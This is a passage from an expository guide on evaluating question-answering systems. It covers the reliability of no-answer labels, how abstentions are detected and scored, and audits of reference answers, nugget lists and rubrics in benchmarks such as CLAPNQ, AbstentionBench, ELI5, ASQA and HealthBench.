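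Applying the no-answer label to more text than was originally searched is riskier. In CLAPNQ's retrieval test, systems read three passages that a search tool had picked from 178,891 passages in 4,293 articles, but the label was still based on a search of one article. Raters found relevant passages among those retrieved for five of the ten no-answer questions sampled. With so few questions, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81%, and a relevant passage doesn't necessarily answer the question.

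Even so, the result makes the abstention scores in that test hard to interpret. The small model that Rosenthal and colleagues trained abstained on 86.8% of the no-answer test questions when it saw the single random passage, and on 45.9% when it saw three retrieved ones. Rosenthal and colleagues suspect that many of the questions had become answerable. If half had, a perfect system would abstain on only half and appear to fail on the rest.

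Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues (2025), in *MTRAG*, avoided this problem by letting annotators search the same collection as the systems. An annotator wrote a question in a live chat, checked the retrieved passages, searched for better ones and corrected the system's reply. The annotator then recorded whether the collection could answer the question fully, partly or not at all. This label applies to the text the systems search, but it still depends on the search tool and on how long the annotator kept looking. However, when Katsis and colleagues tested reply writing alone, they supplied no passages with the unanswerable questions, so a system could abstain simply because it had nothing to read.

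Crowdworkers can also write questions that are unanswerable by design, which makes a search unnecessary. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) describe SQuAD 2.0, for which workers wrote more than 50,000 such questions meant to look answerable. A strong system of the time scored 86 F1 on the earlier SQuAD and 66 on the new version. Asai and Choi's comparison with Google queries showed that later models could usually identify the unanswerable questions by reading the paragraph.

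Real queries are a harder test, but their labels are less reliable. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) includes a manual check of 100 errors by an answerability classifier, half from SQuAD and half from Natural Questions. The label appeared to be wrong in 26 cases, including 11 of the 25 errors on unanswerable Natural Questions items. The researchers checked only questions where the classifier disagreed with the label, so the figures show where bad labels are concentrated but are weak evidence of how common they are.

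### An audit of "not enough information"

Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, made a more careful check in fact verification. Systems in that field decide whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or gives "not enough information", a label much like "no answer".

The study paired scientific claims from SciFact, a benchmark built on research abstracts, with text that was meant to be relevant but not sufficient to settle the claim. Some of the text came from a keyword search, and the rest came from documents cited for the claim, with the sentences that settle it left out. Two annotators independently judged 250 pairs without seeing the intended labels, any model's predictions or how each pair was made.

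The evidence was insufficient in 223 of the 250 pairs. The other 27 (10.8%) had the wrong label, because the evidence supported the claim in 14 and refuted it in 13. The 95% interval for the error rate is 7% to 15%.

| What the annotators judged | Pairs | Same judgement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of five labels fits | 250 | 94.4% | 0.732 |
| Whether "not enough information" is valid | 250 | 94.8% | 0.743 |
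| What kind of insufficiency it is, if both found one | 215 | 54.9% | 0.363 |

The annotators agreed well on whether the evidence was enough but poorly on what was wrong with it, such as whether it came close to settling the claim or only shared its broad topic. They resolved their 14 disagreements over the main label by discussion.

Qiu and colleagues chose the pairs to be hard, so 10.8% is not the error rate of SciFact's own labels. In a second audit of 122 pairs, which kept the claim or the source document the same, the error rate was 3.3%. Also, all 250 pairs in the first audit were supposed to be insufficient, and annotators who noticed this may have come to expect it and so missed some errors.

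The study also shows that the way no-answer items are made affects what a classifier learns to recognise. Qiu and colleagues trained a small classifier on items where a fixed placeholder stood in for the missing evidence. It recognised every placeholder item in the test but none of 54 hard pairs that the annotators had confirmed as insufficient. Training on text about unrelated claims raised the share of hard pairs it recognised to 22%, and training on near misses from the keyword search raised it to 69%.

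They found the same problem in Qwen2.5-7B, a general language model. Without extra training, it recognised 96% of the hard pairs, partly because it chose "not enough information" too readily. After training on placeholders, it recognised 1%. A system can therefore score highly on no-answer items just by noticing missing or irrelevant text. CLAPNQ's random passages probably fall between unrelated text and near misses, since they come from the right page.

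### Recognising an abstention

Before scoring a reply to a no-answer question, someone has to decide whether it is an abstention. For CLAPNQ, Rosenthal and colleagues searched replies for phrases such as "I don't know", with a different list for each model. This takes little effort, but it can misclassify replies. It can miss an abstention such as "The passage describes the game's setting but not the plot of its Zombies mode", which is a good reply to anyone who wanted that plot, and it can count "I don't know the exact year, but it was probably 1987" as an abstention even though it gives an answer.

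Matching a phrase works better when a system has learned to use it. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes a model trained to put "I don't know" in a box, so the researchers could look for the box. They used a judge model to detect abstention in the ordinary model they compared it with, so part of the difference in scores could come from the two detection methods.

The judge came from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions on which a system should abstain. Some questions come with a text that lacks the answer, while others are ambiguous, subjective or based on a false premise. The judge, Meta's small model Llama 3.1 8B, reads each reply and outputs "yes" or "no". Kirichenko and colleagues tell it to count a reply as an abstention if it expresses uncertainty, adds caveats, answers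 only part of the question, disputes the premise or gives an answer for each possible meaning.

To test the judge, three of the researchers labelled 300 replies as full abstentions, partial abstentions or answers, and discussed every reply they didn't all agree on. They used half the labels to improve the judge and half to measure its accuracy. It was right 88% of the time and missed 17% of the abstentions. Kirichenko and colleagues don't report how often the three agreed before these discussions, so it is hard to know how many of the judge's errors were on replies that people also found difficult.

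The judge also receives the benchmark's label for whether the system should abstain. It is told that this label can be wrong and that it should rely mostly on the question and reference answers. Still, seeing the label may lead the judge to read a borderline reply more generously or to repeat a mistake in the label. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) still used this design in September 2026. It would be safer to have the judge classify the reply first and compare the result with the label afterwards.

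Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, but the judge normally reads only the final answer. When Kirichenko and colleagues also gave it the reasoning, it found more abstentions but made more false detections, because the models of early 2025 often expressed doubt while thinking and then gave a definite answer. Scoring the final answer is better, since a doubt that the asker never sees doesn't help them.

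### Replies between an answer and a refusal

A broad definition of abstention is reasonable when the aim is to catch systems that answer with unjustified confidence. But it gives the same mark to replies of very different value, and some correct replies don't fit any of the scoring categories.

| Reply | How AbstentionBench counts it | What to record instead |
|---|---|---|
| Answers one part and says that the text lacks the rest | Abstention | Support for the part answered, and whether the reply names the right gap |
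| Corrects a false presupposition | Abstention | Whether the correction is true and what text supports it |
| Gives a true answer that is not in the passage | Not an abstention, so a failure on a no-answer item | Truth and support, as separate marks |
| Abstains and explains what is missing | Abstention, the same as "I don't know" | An abstention, with a separate mark for the explanation |

Partial answers need the most care in scoring. *Partial Evidence Bench* (2026) tests systems on questions that a full set of documents would answer, when the user has permission to see only some of them. A system can still give a useful summary if it states what it could not access. According to the paper, a benchmark that rewards only abstention would miss the value of that summary, while one that rewards only answer quality would push systems to make their answers sound more complete than they are. Katsis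 and colleagues' label for partly answerable questions allows for such replies, because scorers then expect both some content and an acknowledgement that something is missing.

If someone asks which Harry Potter film came out in 2008, the best reply is that none did, because the studio moved the sixth film to 2009. Under Kirichenko and colleagues' instructions, this reply counts as an abstention, even though it tells the asker everything they need. Accuracy doesn't matter when deciding whether a reply is an abstention under these instructions, so a reply claiming that the studio had moved the film to 2012 would also count. A scorer can avoid this by storing the right correction with the question and checking the reply against it.

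An answer from outside the passage is a fault only if the system was told to use nothing else. GPT-3.5's reply that Simon Pegg played Scotty was true, but the passage didn't support it, and a scorer should record both facts. Kirichenko and colleagues left another team's adaptation of Natural Questions out of their benchmark because a system could answer many of the supposedly unanswerable queries without any passage. This avoids unfair penalties, but it leaves the benchmark with fewer real search queries, which are the most likely to get a half-supported answer.

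An abstention can also be informative. For *Question Answering for Privacy Policies* (2019), legal experts examined 573 questions that companies' privacy policies did not answer. Of those that were relevant and clearly worded, 95.7% were about something a reader could reasonably expect a policy to cover. A reply that the policy doesn't specify whether the company sells personal data gives the reader a reason for caution, which "I don't know" does not.

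*Abstain-R1* (2026) gives credit for this kind of detail. Its test includes a reference explanation of why each question has no answer, and a judge model compares the system's explanation with it. Two raters also checked 100 explanations, half of which the judge had accepted. The researchers concluded that the judge was probably too strict, which makes sense if there are several good ways to explain what is missing.

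When a question is unclear, asking about it is often better than abstaining. *MTRAG-UN* (Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues, 2026) uses one judge model to detect "I don't know" replies and another to detect requests for clarification. "I can't answer because I don't have your location" does not count as a request, because it doesn't ask for the location. In a check of 80 replies, the clarification judge was right 96.2% of the time. The preferred reply depends on how many meanings are plausible. With two or three, the system should briefly answer each and ask which one the user meant. With four to eight, it should list them, and with more, it should just ask for clarification.

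### Scoring both kinds of question

A system that always abstained would get full marks on no-answer items, so a system's score on them means little unless it is also tested on answerable questions. Two of the models that Rosenthal and colleagues trained for CLAPNQ's retrieval test abstained on more than 80% of the no-answer test questions, but one of them answered only a little more than half of the answerable ones.

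Pairs of nearly identical questions can show whether a system abstains when it should. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) uses 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, each in two versions, one with the correct option and one without it. Across eight models, the rate of abstention when the correct option was present ranged from zero to 63%. Removing that option raised the rate by only about five percentage points on average. Some models abstained often but were not much more likely to do so when they should. The paper recommends reporting three figures together: how often a system abstains when it should answer, how often it answers when it should abstain, and how often its answers are correct.

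*AgentAbstain* (2026) applies the same idea to agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with software tools. It has 263 pairs of tasks, each with one task to complete and one to decline. In the July 2026 results, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on 91.7% of the tasks it should have completed but declined only 43.6% of those it should have declined. Averaging the two scores would obscure the second result. Paired accuracy, which measures both skills together, ranged from 33.0% to 59.5% across 17 models, though newer models have since overtaken most of them.

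Combining these figures into one score requires deciding how much to penalize a wrong answer. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that four widely used benchmarks give no credit for abstaining. A blind guess on a question with four options then earns a quarter of a point on average, so guessing always has a higher expected score than abstaining. If a correct answer instead earns one point, an abstention earns none, and a wrong answer loses *c* points, answering has the higher expected score only when the chance of being right is above *c*/(1 + *c*). That threshold is 50% when *c* is 1 and 75% when *c* is 3.

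This works well for short answers that are either right or wrong. A long answer may mix well-supported claims with guesses, so a scorer would have to apply the penalty to each claim and decide separately how much credit to give an honest statement of ignorance.

### Auditing no-answer labels

Auditors should start with a random sample of the stored no-answer labels. If they check 200 and find 16 wrong, they can estimate an error rate of 8%, with a 95% interval of about 5% to 13%. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected version of a benchmark about long documents, looked for errors mainly among questions that one system had answered confidently and got wrong, instead of drawing a random sample. This found bad labels efficiently but, as the paper acknowledges, left the error rate of the whole benchmark unknown. Auditors can do this kind of targeted search after they have checked the random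 sample.

For each item in the sample, a new rater searches again for an answer, first in the passage, then on the rest of the page and then in the whole collection that systems will use. The rater records where any answer is found. The "no answer" label is wrong if the passage contains an answer, but if an answer appears only elsewhere, the label is right for the passage and wrong for a retrieval test.

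At least two raters then label the item without seeing the old label or each other's. The auditors should mix in a similar number of items with stored answers, so that the raters don't come to expect "no answer". The auditors can then also find items that have a stored answer but should be labeled "no answer". Rosenthal and colleagues found this error in BoolQ, where annotators could not answer some of the questions already labeled "yes" or "no". The auditors keep every vote, including those cast before any discussion.

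Finally, they store a reason with each no-answer label. Since Qiu and colleagues' annotators agreed poorly on fine distinctions, a short list of broad reasons with a sentence of explanation is likely to be more reliable than a long list of categories. A record for the Harry Potter question might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | "what harry potter movie came out in 2008" |
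| Text searched | Wikipedia article on the film series, with the date of the version |
| Original votes | None of five raters found an answer |
| Reason | False presupposition |
| Explanation | No film came out in 2008. The studio moved the sixth to 2009. |
| Good reply | Says that there was none, and preferably mentions the delay |
| New votes | One entry per rater, with anything found and where |

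Later users can check a correction only if the record explains it. MMLongBench-Doc-V2 gives no reasoning for 13 of its corrections. It also lists about 95 items on which a capable system disagreed with the stored answer but the answer could not be proved wrong. It leaves those answers unchanged and documents the doubt. When raters still disagree after a second search, auditors can likewise mark the item as contested and keep the votes on both sides.

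## Writing and checking reference answers

The reference answer to an answerable question can be one acceptable answer, a list of points that any good answer must contain, or the best answer. If the reference is one acceptable answer, a different reply may be just as good. If it is a list of required points, a reply that omits one is incomplete, but replies can freely add other points. Differing from the reference is a fault in itself only if the reference is the best answer, and few questions that need a paragraph-long answer have a single best one. Benchmark makers mostly collect acceptable answers but often score systems as if these were the best ones.

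### Word overlap with human answers

*Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (Krishna, Roy and Iyyer, 2021) showed serious problems with using reference answers in ELI5, a collection of about 270,000 questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The questions used for testing had an average of 12 human answers each, which served as references.

The usual score was ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the series has *k* words and the texts have *m* and *n*, the score is 2*k*/(*m* + *n*), here multiplied by 100. With several references, a system's score is the highest it gets against any one of them.

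| Text compared with the references | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| RAG, a system from 2020 that searched Wikipedia | 16.1 |
| A random answer to some other question | 16.2 |
| BART + DPR, another such system | 18.5 |
| The question itself, copied five times | 20.0 |
| The longest human answer, against the other human answers | 21.2 |
| Krishna and colleagues' own system | 24.4 |
| The two most similar human answers, against each other | 26.2 |

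Copying out the question scored higher than both of the older systems, and an answer to an unrelated question tied with one of them. Krishna and colleagues' system scored higher than the longest human answer, yet volunteers who compared the two preferred the human answer 68% of the time and the system's 14% of the time. The systems are now outdated, but the weakness of the score doesn't depend on them, because copying a question or picking a random answer requires no system.

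The question appears five times because longer texts score higher. A copied question also contains the names and nouns that a good answer would use. Beyond those, two good answers to "What causes traffic?" may share few words. Some of the low overlap between human answers is specific to Reddit, where people can read the existing replies and try to add something new.

The volunteers' votes suggest that the references were mostly decent and that the problem was how answers were compared with them. A person or a good judge model can match a point in an answer to the same point worded differently in the reference, but neither can use the reference to credit a point missing from it.

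### Correct answers that the reference lacks

Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, looked for such missing answers. They took 301 questions from the short-answer version of Natural Questions and gathered 1,490 distinct answers from 12 systems. Two team members judged each answer using a search engine, without knowing which system had produced it or whether it was one of the benchmark's gold answers. A third person voted when they disagreed.

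They accepted 493 answers that matched nothing on the gold lists. About half (50.3%) expressed a gold answer in different words, such as a full sentence about Michael Jordan's return to basketball where the list had only "1995". Another 20.6% answered questions that call for a list or an example. For instance, the gold list of government monopolies in the United States didn't include the Postal Service. A further 15.0% differed from the gold answer in level of detail, as with "1960" and "July 4, 1960" for the day the American flag gained its fiftieth star.

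About 14% of the mismatches came from an ambiguous question or a wrong reference answer. For example, the benchmark listed the K'iche' as the largest ethnic group in Mexico, whereas Kamalloo and colleagues give mestizos. Software that recognises paraphrases can correctly accept most reworded answers. But the automatic judges of 2023 did barely better than exact matching when the reference answer was wrong or the question was ambiguous.

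Missing answers lowered some systems' scores more than others. After the team added the accepted answers to the gold lists, the score of one version of InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, rose from 33.9% to 75.8%. It overtook the previous leader on these questions, whose score rose from 53.2% to 73.1%. Systems trained on a benchmark's own answers have probably learned its phrasing, so an incomplete reference favours them.

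The two judges disagreed on 202 of the 1,490 answers, or 13.6%. Most of these disputes arose from three sorts of question:

- ambiguous ones, such as "what is the corporate tax rate in great britain"
- ones that ask for a list, such as "who dies in the lost city of z"
- ones whose answer changes with time, such as "latest series of keeping up with the kardashians"

The tax question doesn't mention a year, and the question about deaths doesn't specify how many of the dead an answer must name. The gold lists were also incomplete for questions like these, so extending a list doesn't remove the disagreement. Here the third person's vote decided what went into the list, and later users see only the final list.

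### References tied to one passage

Seven trained annotators wrote CLAPNQ's references from single passages, spending about five minutes on each round of writing or revising. Members of the same team later rated answers to 40 answerable questions and compared each reference with the answers of two systems.

When the systems worked from the original passage, the small model that Rosenthal and colleagues trained won 66% of its comparisons, and the reference won 57%. The models are now outdated, and each figure pools wins over both rivals, so it doesn't show how often the model beat the reference directly. With 40 questions, the nine-point gap may also be chance. Still, the raters clearly didn't treat the reference as the best answer. Rosenthal and colleagues looked at several cases in which raters preferred the model's answer to a good reference, and found that the raters liked how the model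 copied directly from the passage. Another group of raters might have preferred the rewritten version.

The references did worse when the systems read three retrieved passages instead. Their average faithfulness score fell from 3.9 to 3.0 out of 4 and their win rate fell to 33%, although the references themselves were unchanged. Raters considered only 32 of the 40 references faithful to any of the retrieved passages, compared with 38 and 39 answers from the two systems.

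A reference can be true and complete but have no support in the text a system was given. Rosenthal and colleagues acknowledge that a system can also give a good answer from facts that the original passage didn't contain. When a system is given different passages, a scorer can still use the reference as a guide to content, but has to check whether those passages support the system's answer.

### Wrong and outdated answer keys

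Several recent audits have rechecked reference answers after publication. In the most thorough, *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very difficult questions from many fields. Experts judged each item, and the team compared the stored answer with repeated attempts by several models. The team accepted only 668 items as published and repaired 1,143. The other 689 remain uncertain, some because the experts could not agree and some because the questions required knowledge outside the team's fields.

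A repair could be to the question, the answer or the worked solution, so these figures don't show how many answers were wrong. On the revised benchmark, eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average, and 30 to 40 points higher on items whose original question or answer contained an error. Part of the gain may come from the method, because the auditors saw models' answers when deciding which items were faulty, although experts made the final decision.

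*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) gives a clearer count for the physics questions in the same exam. Of the 99 it reviewed closely, 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or physically impossible. Others had more than one defensible answer. For example, one question about material fatigue requires a maximum number of load cycles. The reference answer assumes ten million, but one million is an equally standard choice, and a system that uses it loses the mark.

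Medical keys can also go out of date. For *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 judged the keys of 612 multiple-choice questions without seeing how other models had answered them. It could judge a key "outdated", or correct but with an equally defensible alternative. A second reviewer then tried to defend the faulted keys, and 125 of the 136 objections survived. This is not the error rate of the benchmarks as a whole, because most of the 612 were questions on which leading models disagreed or every model failed. Clinicians had not yet reviewed the objections. Removing the 125 questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points and changed the order of the twelve models in only one place.

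*Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026), however, cites an audit of database questions in which correcting the questions and reference queries changed how the methods ranked.

*Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, collected every item in 15 test sets that at least one strong model had apparently got wrong. For about half of the items it then removed, at least two of three judges attributed the apparent error to an incorrect gold answer. This method can't find an incorrect gold answer that all the models agree with.

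Auditors also need to separate a wrong key from other faults, which replacing the key would not fix. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes wrong keys from ambiguous questions and from grading faults, such as a program that accepts "4" but rejects "4.00".

Software-generated references deserve particular suspicion. In *ClinicalBench* (2026), a program drew the references from hospital records. It confused drugs ordered during a stay with drugs prescribed at discharge, and every reference in the category about changes was wrong. Faulty references caused 63% of the cases in which the automatic scorer marked down a good answer. A single physician, who had also designed the system under test, made these judgements, so an outside check would be useful.

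Some errors take little effort to catch before release. Contributors to the workshop that produced *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) had to write out the full solution to each of their questions, and in several cases this revealed a mistake in the contributor's own answer. *IslamicTurathBench* (2026), a benchmark on Islamic scholarship, used a trial run to pick out suspicious items. Experts then corrected 112 questions (3.2% of the total), making 78 changes to gold answers and 58 to the rules on which answers count.

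Time-dependent questions need a date as well. An undated reference answer to "When does the next episode of iZombie air?" would be correct only by chance, because the correct answer was different in February and May 2018.

Most of these audits cover short answers, where an error is fairly easy to see. A reference answer of several sentences has more places for a mistake, and a reader can easily miss one wrong clause in an otherwise correct paragraph.

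### Several references, or one for every reading

Storing several references is the simplest remedy for a reference that is acceptable but narrow. For *WHBench* (2026), a benchmark on women's health, four to six experts answered each question without seeing each other's answers. Their answers show which points practitioners raise independently, which Reddit threads can't show. Collecting them takes four to six times as much expert work as collecting one. The experts' answers averaged 94 words, while models typically write 200 to 500, so even several references may leave much of a model's answer uncovered.

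ELI5 already had a dozen references per question, but its overlap score was still a poor measure of answer quality. Multiple references also require a scoring rule for when they conflict. If an answer is scored only against the reference it matches best, it can get full credit for taking either side of a dispute, while an answer that fairly describes both sides may match neither reference well.

Reference answers can be written more systematically when questions are ambiguous. *ASQA* (Stelmakh, Luan and colleagues, 2022) started from questions for which AmbigQA's workers had found several readings, each with its own short answer. Annotators then wrote one long answer that covered all the readings and explained how they were related. For example, an answer about who ruled France in 1830 needs to give both rulers and explain that a revolution came between them.

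Stelmakh and colleagues score a system's long answer by testing what a reader could learn from it. They give the answer to a reading-comprehension model, ask it the separate question for each reading, and compare its replies with the stored short answers. The average over readings, then over questions, is called Disambig-F1. They combine it with word overlap in one score:

DR = √(Disambig-F1 × ROUGE-L)

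Because the two parts are multiplied, a high score on one can't make up for a very low score on the other. Repeating the question eight times earned 15.3 on ROUGE-L but only 0.2 out of 100 on Disambig-F1. This fixes the worst fault of the ELI5 scores. But Disambig-F1 measures only how much of the required information is present, so it doesn't directly penalize an invented extra reading.

All 27 annotators studied the instructions, attended a video session and took a five-question exam. Some left out whole readings of the question in their first attempts, but their exam answers were consistently good. In the finished dataset, two annotators' answers to the same question scored 49.6 against each other on ROUGE-L, compared with 16.9 in ELI5. Stelmakh and colleagues warn that this figure may be inflated because both annotators saw the same list of readings.

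That list also involves subjective choice. The annotators doubted the readings for 474 questions, and the team dropped all of these questions, although some of the doubts may have been misunderstandings. In a check of 45 questions, reference answers covered 94.3% of the listed readings, while answers by people who had to find the readings themselves covered 52.7%. These people had no special training, but the gap suggests that even a conscientious writer would often fail a test based on someone else's readings.

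The list of readings also determines how much each correct answer counts. For the question of when "under God" was added to the American Pledge of Allegiance, the list has five readings but only three different dates. Two of the readings have the answer 14 June 1954, when the change became law. An answer that gives only this date, which is probably the one most people want, covers two of the five readings. If the list's writer had merged the overlapping readings, the same answer would have covered one of three.

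Parts of ASQA's references also lack evidence in the supplied text. When Rosenthal and colleagues had raters compare answers to 20 ASQA questions, the references won only 40% of their comparisons, while three small trained models won 61% to 65%. The raters found the references appropriate but less faithful because of the missing evidence.

### Nugget lists

A nugget is one fact that a good answer should contain, stated so that a rater can decide whether an answer includes it. The idea dates from the 2003 question-answering contest at TREC, a series of evaluations run by the US standards institute NIST. In *The Great Nugget Recall* (2025), Pradeep, Campos and colleagues revived it for long answers with retrieved sources. An assessor reads the relevant documents and lists up to 20 nuggets, marking each as "vital" if a good answer must have it or "okay" if it is merely worth having. The assessor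 then marks each nugget as supported, partly supported or not supported by each system's answer.

The main score is the share of vital nuggets that the answer fully supports:

vital score = vital nuggets fully supported / all vital nuggets

A second score does the same for all nuggets. Partial support earns nothing in either.

For example, CLAPNQ's reference answer to "what is the story of call of duty zombie" has 38 words on the 2065 setting and the two zombie modes. Suppose one system replies, "The main story follows a squad of black ops soldiers in 2065. Zombies is a separate mode, and the passage does not describe its plot." Another replies, "Call of Duty: Black Ops III takes place in 2025 in a world facing upheaval from climate change. The game features a standalone Zombies mode."

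The soldiers reply is better because it gives the right year, identifies whose story it is and notes what is missing. Both replies have 25 words, and the reference has 38. The soldiers reply shares 8 words with the reference in the same order, so its ROUGE-L is 2 × 8/(25 + 38), or 25 out of 100. The 2025 reply shares 24 words and scores 76. A human scorer would catch the wrong year, but one who checked the replies against the reference's contents would still mark the soldiers reply down for leaving out climate change and Nightmares, and would give it no credit for the soldiers, because they aren't in the reference.

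Now suppose that a rater writes this list from the passage:

| Nugget | Importance | Soldiers reply | 2025 reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| The story follows a group of black ops soldiers | Vital | Supported | Not supported |
| It is set in 2065 | Vital | Supported | Not supported |
| Zombies is a separate mode | Vital | Supported | Supported |
| Climate change and new technologies have upset the world | Okay | Not supported | Partly supported |
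| A "Nightmares" mode turns the enemies into zombies | Okay | Not supported | Not supported |

The soldiers reply now scores 100% on the vital nuggets, and the 2025 reply scores 33%. On all five nuggets, they score 60% and 20%.

Under the list, an answer earns no credit for admitting that the plot is missing, and it loses no more points for giving the wrong year than for leaving the year out. Another rater might call the Nightmares mode vital because the asker mentioned zombies, which would lower the soldiers reply's score to 75%. A rater who thinks the question is about the plot of the Zombies mode would reject the whole list, since the passage contains no nugget that answers it.

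In real lists, too, how finely the writer divides a topic can affect the score as much as what the writer considers important. Pradeep and colleagues print five sample nuggets from each of two lists for a question on how African rulers contributed to the triangular slave trade. In the sample from a model-written list, one system's answer fully supports two of the four vital nuggets. In the sample from an assessor-edited list, only one nugget is vital and the answer supports it, so the vital score would rise from 50% to 100%. The score over all five nuggets would fall from 40% to 20%, because the edited sample has separate "okay" nuggets for the sale of war captives, criminals and debtors.

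Assessors marked a smaller share of nuggets as vital than the model did. On 20 topics where they wrote the lists themselves, 59% of their nuggets were vital, compared with 70% of the model's. On 36 topics where they edited a model's draft, the figures were 61% and 66%.

Writing a list by hand took about two and a half hours per topic, so writing lists for all 301 topics in the 2024 contest would have taken about 750 hours. Editing a draft took about an hour. Assessors completed 56 topics in all.

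Drafts save time, but the choice of nuggets still affects the scores for individual questions. Pradeep and colleagues compared rankings of 45 entries using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. When a model both wrote and matched the nuggets, its overall ranking was close to the assessors' (0.89 with edited lists, 0.73 with handwritten ones). For single topics with edited lists, the average agreement was only 0.49, rising to 0.66 when the model matched nuggets supplied by the assessors. Lists made with less human work are therefore better suited to ranking systems than to explaining why a particular answer failed.

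Nugget scores measure only coverage. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026) describes a later contest in which a nugget counts only if the report also cites evidence for it. The organisers separately score how many of the report's sentences have support. A nugget can have several accepted answers, any of which earns full credit, and this helps when sources differ.

*Insider Knowledge* (2026) points out that if a model wrote the nuggets, a competent system can guess many of them and write its answer to fit. To study this, the researchers needed nuggets that no model had influenced, and they found only one suitable public collection.

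### Question-specific rubrics

A rubric extends the nugget list to things other than facts, and can subtract points for harmful advice or irrelevance. The best-known example is HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of 5,000 health conversations. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) counts 57,237 instances in which HealthBench applies a criterion to a conversation. In 86% of these, a physician wrote the criterion for that specific conversation. The rest use a set of 34 shared criteria, each applied where at least two thirds of the clinicians agreed it was relevant.

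Criteria written for a single question can describe a good answer much more precisely than a general form can, but they can also contradict each other. *JHealthBench-L* (2026) reports that clinicians adapting HealthBench for Japan found such a contradiction in the rubric for a 50-year-old's question about cancer screening. Two criteria each gave seven points for material such as screening for other conditions and general lifestyle advice, while four others penalised straying from the question, so no answer could satisfy all six. The reviewer rewrote the two criteria to reward safety advice within the scope of the question.

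Criteria can also conflict with the evidence. *Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) used a language model, with some manual checks, to compare the rubrics of HealthBench Professional, a related benchmark, with medical guidelines. Of 985 clinical criteria, 881 had support in the relevant guideline and 28 contradicted it. The guideline didn't address another 67, which could still be correct because physicians know things that guidelines leave out. For the remaining nine, the guideline noted a lack of evidence or consensus.

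Some rubric items are true but unimportant. In *ResearchQA* (2025), experts who reviewed rubrics for scholarly questions thought that an answer would be worse without what an item covers in only 69% to 74% of cases, depending on how the rubric was made. They also found that 11% of the items a model wrote from memory were empty, unclear or wrong, and some required papers that don't exist.

Point values raise the same problem as vital nuggets, but with finer gradations. *WHBench* also has a rubric, which deducts five points for failing a safety criterion and one for failing a formatting criterion. Most people would agree that safety should count for more, but few could defend the exact ratio. *GAPS* (2025) objects that HealthBench's physicians gave no clear reason for ranking one criterion above another, and proposes generating rubrics automatically from guidelines and graded evidence. This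 makes a criterion easier to trace to its source, but someone still has to decide which guideline applies and what to do when a patient doesn't fit it.

Experts are also scarce. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (2026) calls expert rubrics the bottleneck in its field, since generated ones have fallen short of them in comparisons so far. The review recommends that researchers studying generated legal rubrics treat an expert's rubric as a reference, not the only right answer, and classify each departure from it before counting it as an error. That is sensible for any reference, though it gives up some of the speed that made the rubric attractive. The review also doubts that criteria fixed in advance can capture qualities such as judgement and persuasiveness.

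### References that experts have checked

Instead of writing new references, a team can have experts check existing ones. Fan, Ling and colleagues (2026) did this in *LFQA-E* for a benchmark of 1,625 questions and 7,649 pairs of answers in 15 subjects. Another version of the paper, with slightly fewer questions, describes the process. The Chinese references come from the answer keys to practice papers for the college entrance examination and to postgraduate entrance examinations. The English ones are top-ranked Reddit answers to questions from the previous six months. Two experts checked whether each reference contained all the information needed to answer its question, and the team discarded the reference if either expert said it did not. The experts' kappa for this decision was 0.78.

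Having two experts check each reference removes those that are plainly wrong or incomplete, and takes much less work than writing them. An answer that passes is acceptable but not necessarily the best one. An examination key at least lists what the examiners wanted, whereas a popular Reddit answer contains the points one writer chose, even if two experts consider it sufficient. Discarding every reference that either expert rejected probably also removed some of the questions on which experts would disagree most.

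Other raters then used the references to decide which of two answers was more informative and complete, or whether they tied. Before starting, each rater had to reach 90% agreement with the team's labels on 35 items. A comparison took about seven minutes. Two raters judged each pair, and their kappa was about 0.65, which is good for long answers but well short of full agreement.

The procedure helps explain why raters still differed. Each rater first picked out the key information in the reference and then looked for it in the two answers, so each in effect made a private list of nuggets. Two raters could accept the same reference, read both answers carefully and still choose different winners because they had picked out different points. Storing those points with each vote would take raters little extra time and would let readers see whether the raters disagreed about what the answers contained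 or about which points mattered.

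## Choosing raters and the form of their judgement

If two raters accept the same reference and still prefer different answers, adding more references won't resolve their disagreement. It can help to choose raters and a form of judgement that suit the evaluation's purpose.

Raters of long answers may be crowd workers, who do short paid tasks online, or assessors whom an organisation has trained. They may also be specialists, who judge questions either near their own subject or on the exact topic they research. Any of them can choose between answers, score each quality of an answer, or label each claim as supported or unsupported by a text, but the choice of rater limits the choice of form. A careful crowd worker can check a sentence against a paragraph, but usually can't tell whether an answer about contract law has left out the leading case.

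### Crowd workers and specialists

Krishna and colleagues had volunteers compare human and machine answers to questions on history, politics and biology. Most of the volunteers were graduate students in computer science. They could use Wikipedia, and spent about two minutes on each pair. In interviews afterwards, they said they often didn't know the subject well enough to assess correctness and that specialists would judge it better. They also found long answers hard to compare, especially when one part was correct and the rest repeated or contradicted itself.

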